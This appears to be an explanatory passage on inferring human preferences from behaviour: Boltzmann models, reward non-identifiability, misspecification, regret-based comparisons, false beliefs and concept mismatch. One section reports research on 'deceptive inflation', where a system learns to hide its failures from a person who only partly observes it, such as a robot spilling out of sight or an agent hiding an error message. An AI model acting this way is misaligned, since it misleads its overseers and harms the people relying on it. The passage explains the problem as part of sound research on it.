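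Repeated questions make this worse. If the machine asks about ten pairs, each with slightly different left and right routes, and the person answers "right" every time, the product rule raises "prefers right" to 0.99. But a factor missing from the model, such as a draught from the window on the left, would affect all ten answers in the same way. In the extreme case, the ten answers together provide no more evidence than one, and the belief should be 0.64. Treating the answers as independent is the same mistake as giving three neighbouring routes independent random terms, except that it overcounts observations instead of options.

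An engineer could reduce the problem by giving less weight to answers about similar pairs, much as the clone-robust methods do for language models. But if a person answers each question afresh, this would throw away useful data. Repeating some of the questions on another day would help show whether the person does.

### One reliability for every source

Someone who can easily tell which of two movements is better may struggle to guide a seven-jointed arm through either of them. If the robot uses the same rationality coefficient for comparisons and demonstrations, a clumsy demonstration can outweigh the person's more reliable comparisons.

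Suppose there is one route on each side of the table, and the machine starts by considering the three kinds of person equally likely. The owner's three demonstrations all end up on the left, but the owner answers "right" in two comparisons. The results table shows the machine's beliefs when it uses β = 1 for everything and when it uses β = 0.2 for the demonstrations.

| | Prefers left | Indifferent | Prefers right |
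|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 for both sources | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.2 for demonstrations, 1 for comparisons | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

With the same coefficient, "prefers left" is three times as likely as "prefers right", but with separate coefficients, "prefers right" is more than four times as likely.

DemPref uses a hand-set coefficient for demonstrations that is much lower than the one for comparisons. The simulated arm learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, perhaps because even this low value was too high for demonstrations of such poor quality.

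In principle, the robot can learn the ratio between the coefficients from the person's behaviour. Suppose the same routes are available in comparisons and demonstrations, and someone picks the right-hand route in 75% of comparisons but only 55% of demonstrations. The Boltzmann rule then implies that the coefficient for comparisons is about five times as high as the one for demonstrations. Estimating this ratio takes many repetitions and assumes that both kinds of evidence reflect the same reward.

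That assumption can fail even for skilled demonstrators. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people don't want a self-driving car to drive as aggressively as they do. Lowering the coefficient would make the car rely less on its owner's driving, but the demonstrations would still favour aggressive driving. The car would have to learn from comparisons that its owner wants a gentler ride.

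## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

A car that copies its owner's aggressive driving goes wrong because its design assumes that people drive the way they want to be driven. Inferring goals from behaviour always requires some assumption about how the two are connected, and more data won't correct a false one. If a machine treats a habit or a misunderstanding as a choice, each repetition strengthens its inference of the wrong goal.

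### Wanting something and being good at getting it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. One is the reward function, R. The other is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The machine has to work out both parts from the policy alone:

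planner(R) = policy

Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the machine already knows the person's whole policy. Even then, any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Suppose someone always carries the mug round the left of the table. If the planner outputs "go left" for every reward function, this behaviour is equally consistent with wanting to protect the laptop, wanting to soak it, and wanting nothing. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

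The usual response is to favour simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy, because each adds only a few lines of code to it.

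| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does the worst thing |

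A fourth pair reverses both the correct planner and the correct reward function. It describes someone who wants the opposite of what the person wants and is reliably bad at getting it. The Boltzmann rule has the same ambiguity, because β × R = (−β) × (−R). The careful person with β = 1 takes the left route 73% of the time, and so does someone with β = −1 who wants the mug near the laptop and likes long walks. Reversing a pair adds just two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the correct one.

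The last step of the argument is that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about what counts as a mistake, is more complicated than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They point out that an account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, which suggests that labelling something a mistake requires information that isn't in the behaviour.

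This step is the weakest. The reasonable pair may be complicated, but the policy is complicated too, so a reasonable pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. If people's brains contain something like goals and a planner, a short program for their behaviour might have to contain them as well. But this wouldn't rule out the reversed pair, which is always about as simple as the correct one.

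Physicists can accept this kind of ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that no data can change the relative probability of two theories that always make the same predictions, but that either theory will do for making predictions. A robot that has to act on someone's goals, however, can't treat a reward function and its reverse as interchangeable.

### How much does the machine need to assume?

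Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a machine given a few *normative assumptions* can infer the rest from data. These are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that observation alone can't supply. People constantly judge what others want and when they are failing to get it, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

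Some of these assumptions are modest. If we assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose better options over worse ones, we rule out the reversed pair. If we assume that the reward depends only on clearance and length, we rule out a reward for "whatever the person does".

Neither assumption settles the harder cases, in which someone is usually sensible but makes systematic mistakes. If a person pays more for chocolate after writing down a high number, the machine still has to classify this as a bias or a strange taste. Most people would call it a bias, but they would be relying on their own idea of what anyone could want from chocolate.

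### Which errors are harmless?

A machine's model of a person will never be perfect, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a machine that assumes one model while the person follows another. They call the inference robust to this error if every reward function the machine could infer is equivalent to the person's own. Their strict standard of equivalence requires the reward functions to rank all policies in the same order, while their looser one requires only that the same policies are best under both.

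| Model the machine assumes | Errors it tolerates, strict standard | Errors it tolerates, looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice of actions | A wrong β | Any pattern of mistakes, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Perfect choice | Essentially none | None |
| Maximum-entropy choice | A wrong setting for how random the person is | Some others, with no simple description |

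A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

This holds only if the person has a single β. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and C is better than B by 3. The person finds the first comparison easy (β = 2) and the second confusing (β = 0.5). A machine that assumes β = 1 for both will infer that A is better than B by 2 and C is better than B by 1.5, so it will wrongly rank A above C. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for answers that probably reflect a bias, to address errors that vary between answers in this way.

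A wrong discount factor can be harmful. In the earlier example of the door, the window and the desk, the person's discount factor was 0.9. If the machine uses 0.8 instead, the reward function on the right of this table fits the person's choices perfectly.

| | Person's reward | A reward the machine could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Door to window | 0 | 18.7 |
| Window to desk | 3 | −20 |
| Door to desk | 1 | 1 |
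| Return by the window, discount factor 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Return by the window, discount factor 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

With its assumed discount factor of 0.8, the robot calculates returns of 2.7 and 1 for the two routes, the same as the person's. As long as it stays in this room and keeps planning with 0.8, its two errors cancel and it goes by the window. If an engineer later corrects the factor to 0.9, the robot will go straight to the desk, because the window route will then be worth only 0.7.

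Skalse and Abate prove that, in all but trivial environments, a wrong discount factor can cause this kind of failure under any model that potential shaping leaves unchanged. They prove a similar result for a machine that is wrong about the effects of actions. Both results concern the worst reward function that fits the choices. If the engineer in this example had limited every reward to between −10 and 10, no reward function fitting the choices would have favoured the direct route at 0.9.

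The looser standard requires weaker assumptions. A machine that uses the Boltzmann model can find the best policy without the right account of people's mistakes, as long as people take the best action in each situation more often than any other. They don't meet this condition when they make the same mistake most of the time. For example, someone who means to go to bed early but stays up every night will appear to prefer staying up.

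Skalse and Abate also show that none of the three standard models is robust to what they call perturbation. The inferred reward can be sensitive to small changes in how often a person makes rare choices. If a person takes three routes 98.9%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, swapping the last two figures changes each by less than one percentage point but reverses the order of those two routes in the inferred reward.

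### Judging a clip by what it leads to

In the usual model of comparisons, people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car steers out of an imminent crash and scrapes the wall. The second clip has the lower sum because of the scrape, but most people would presumably prefer it.

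Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When each action has only one possible outcome,

regret = best possible return from the start of the clip − (rewards in the clip + best possible return from its end)

The probability of preferring a clip then follows the Boltzmann rule, with minus the regret in place of the sum.

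Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the desk is four steps away. One clip shows a step towards the desk, and the other shows a step away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −1, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The best possible return from the start is −4. After the step towards the desk it is −3, so the regret is −4 − (−1 − 3) = 0. After the step away it is −5, so the regret is −4 − (−1 − 5) = 2. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 88% of the time.

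A machine that assumes people add up rewards would explain this preference by assigning the step towards the desk a reward 2 higher than that of the step away. It would treat the value of what the step leads to as reward for the step itself. In the car example, it might conclude that scraping walls is good.

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface. Coins brought small gains and roadblocks small losses. Participants played the game, then each compared 40–50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

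On preferences not used to fit the models, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the participants' actual answers had typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret described people better than summed reward did, but it left much of what they did unexplained.

Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from these preferences and trained policies on those rewards. The regret model produced a nearly perfect policy more often than the summed-reward model when the set of preferences was small, and both did so every time when it was large. The researchers had collected a second batch of clips purely to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch its policies did worse than moving at random.

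Under the regret model, a robot can also learn more from people who never make mistakes. In the earlier example, a robot could produce B for certain or take a gamble between A and C, and error-free comparisons of the outcomes couldn't show which option the person wanted. Someone who judges by regret evaluates the decision and ignores the luck, so their answers reveal the best policy. If the returns of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, the gamble was the right decision, so this person prefers even the unlucky outcome C to B. If the returns are 3, 2 and 0, they prefer B to both A and C.

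Real people may not be so forgiving of bad luck, and Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how researchers ask the question. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. It takes a lot of computation too, because the machine needs the best possible return under every candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues approximate that return by reusing a set of policies worked out in advance.

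### False beliefs about how the world works

A person can act sensibly on a mistaken belief. In the earlier example, a full mug spilled half the time on the way past the laptop, a spill had a reward of −4, and the detour had a reward of −1. Suppose the owner thinks the mug spills only one time in ten. The owner then expects an average reward of −0.4 from passing the laptop, so with β = 1 they pass it 65% of the time.

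A robot that knows the true risk and assumes that the owner knows it too will underestimate how much the owner minds a spill. It can explain a rate of 65% only if passing the laptop is better than the detour by 0.6, which requires a spill to have a reward of only −0.8. The robot will then carry coffee past the laptop whenever it can, at an average loss of 2 to the owner, who would have been better off with the detour.

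Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, propose learning the person's beliefs first. The person performs several tasks with known goals, such as steering to a marked spot. The machine searches for the beliefs about each action's effects that would make the person's behaviour most probable. When the person later pursues an unknown goal, the machine infers the reward using those beliefs instead of the actions' real effects.

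One training task isn't enough, because a machine trained only on someone steering to one spot can fit every action by assuming the person thought that action would take them straight there. Reddy and colleagues prevent this by using many tasks, or by assuming that the person expects only outcomes that some available action could actually produce.

In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the reward from a demonstrator with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used the beliefs this method had learned. Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play a game about landing a spacecraft. The learned beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the software used them to infer where each player was trying to go and steer there. This shows that people's beliefs about a machine's controls can be wrong in a consistent way. But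 the method assumes that these beliefs don't change, and people who practise with a robot will presumably correct some of them.

### When people see only part of what happened

Someone who compares two recordings may also be wrong about what happened in them. Lang and colleagues, who gave the example of a software agent hiding an error message from its user, assume that the person judges each recording by the average return of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the person thinks each possibility is. This average is the behaviour's apparent return. A machine that assumes the person saw everything will learn the apparent return instead of the true one.

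Suppose the robot always spills when it carries the mug behind the bookcase, where the owner can't see it. The true return is −4, but the owner thinks the chance of a spill is only one in ten, so the apparent return is −0.4. A careful walk in full view has a return of −1, so the robot will learn to go behind the bookcase.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the behaviour increases the amount by which people overestimate it. In the other failure, *overjustification*, the system does its task less well in order to correct an underestimate. A robot that has carried the mug safely might take a longer route to let the owner see that the mug is full. In another of their examples, a software agent fills its log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if the true state determines what people see, any policy that maximises the apparent return but not the true return shows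 at least one of these failures.

Their proposed repair is to include the person's beliefs in the model. If the machine knows that the owner gives a hidden spill a probability of 0.1, it can interpret the apparent return as

−0.4 = (0.9 × return without a spill) + (0.1 × return with a spill)

If the robot also knows that a clean walk has a return of 0, it can work out that a spill has a return of −4. Without that fact, the equation has many solutions. For example, both returns could be −0.4, which would mean that the owner doesn't mind spills at all. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears in some environments, but in others it can be large enough to make the robot's choices very bad. In their proof-of-concept experiments, modelling what people could see improved performance. But this approach requires knowing what people believe about the things they can't see, and Lang and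 colleagues leave open how to find that out.

### When people divide up the scene differently

People also plan with simplified pictures of the world. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In some parts of the city, she can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building. If her picture of the city has only "streets" and "buildings", with no "buildings you can walk through", she will go to the restaurant. A machine that models her as knowing about the short cut will infer that she prefers fast food.

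Rane and colleagues address this by inferring Alice's concepts and preferences together. Suppose she went to the bakery once, when it was on an open street, and to the restaurant twice, when the bakery was behind an unlocked building. If she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite 90% of the time, and if she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there. The table gives the probability of all three trips under each explanation.

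| | Knows about unlocked buildings | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers the restaurant | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A machine that uses only the first column gives "prefers the restaurant" a probability of 0.90. If it uses both columns, with equal starting probabilities, it gives "prefers the bakery" a probability of 0.83.

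Without the trip on the open street, the second column can't separate the two preferences, and "prefers the bakery" falls to 0.36. Inferring two unknowns from one stream of behaviour brings back the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, unless some of the behaviour occurs where the person's concepts don't matter.

Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants similar routes through small mazes and asked what the walker preferred. In the hardest case, the walker had overlooked the short cuts and reached their favourite goal in only one maze out of three. Seventy per cent of participants still identified the favourite correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other cases. This result shows directly that many people allow for what a walker may not have noticed. Participants' answers also correlated at 0.97 with the model that inferred both concepts and preferences, and at 0.76 with the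 one that inferred only preferences, but these correlations are much less informative because each comes from only four cases.

False beliefs and missing concepts have the same effect in the mathematics, since in both cases the person plans for a world that differs from the real one. Rane and colleagues give a limit on the harm:

loss in performance ≤ [γ × largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)²] × largest mismatch between the two worlds

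The formula multiplies the largest reward by 90 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and by 9,900 when γ is 0.99. Small misunderstandings could therefore matter a great deal in long tasks, although the formula gives only the worst case. The repair is also harder outside a maze. Rane and colleagues knew in advance that people might overlook the short cuts, but they acknowledge that real settings have countless features of this kind.

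### Finding out that the model is wrong

An engineer can check a model of human choice by testing how well it predicts new choices, as Knox and colleagues did. But if two explanations predict the same behaviour, the engineer can only tell them apart in situations where the person's goal is already known. Knox and colleagues told participants what everything in the game was worth, and Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known rewards. Both studies made the normative assumption that people were trying to do what the researchers had asked.

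That is a reasonable assumption in a short game, but people may make different mistakes when they pursue goals of their own. Someone who has just learned a delivery game may judge clips differently from someone who has cooked in the same kitchen for twenty years.

Learning the whole planner from data is a more ambitious option. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and reported significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of the person led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This suggests that partly correcting the model is often worthwhile, even though the theorems offer no guarantee.

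### Which errors can a similarity term repair?

Near-copies can break even the looser of Skalse and Abate's conditions, if we treat each whole route as a single action. Suppose a person chooses as LESS predicts and finds each of the three right-hand routes better than the left one by ln 2. They take the left route a third of the time and each right-hand route two ninths of the time, so they take the worst route more often than any other. A reward-only model will rank it first. LESS multiplies the frequency of each right-hand route by three before comparing it with the left route's, and recovers the correct difference of ln 2.

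When people compare two clips, LESS doesn't account for regret or hidden spills, because its correction cancels out. It also doesn't help with the owner who underestimates the risk of a spill, since passing the laptop and taking the detour aren't near-copies. And it can't detect a reversed reward, because the correction is the same whatever the person wants.

LESS offers a partial repair only for mismatched concepts. If a person thinks of many routes as simply "right", LESS can represent that, given suitable features and bandwidth. But it can't represent Alice's ignorance of the short cut, because it can reduce a group of similar routes to about the weight of one route but never to zero. Alice would still seem to have turned down the bakery.

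Similarity judgements could be more useful here than a similarity term. A machine could show Alice three street plans that differ only in what is between her and the bakery: a solid building in the first, an unlocked building in the second and an open gap in the third. If she says that the first two are most alike, she probably doesn't see the unlocked building as a way through. This would give the machine evidence about her concepts that doesn't depend on where she buys her coffee.
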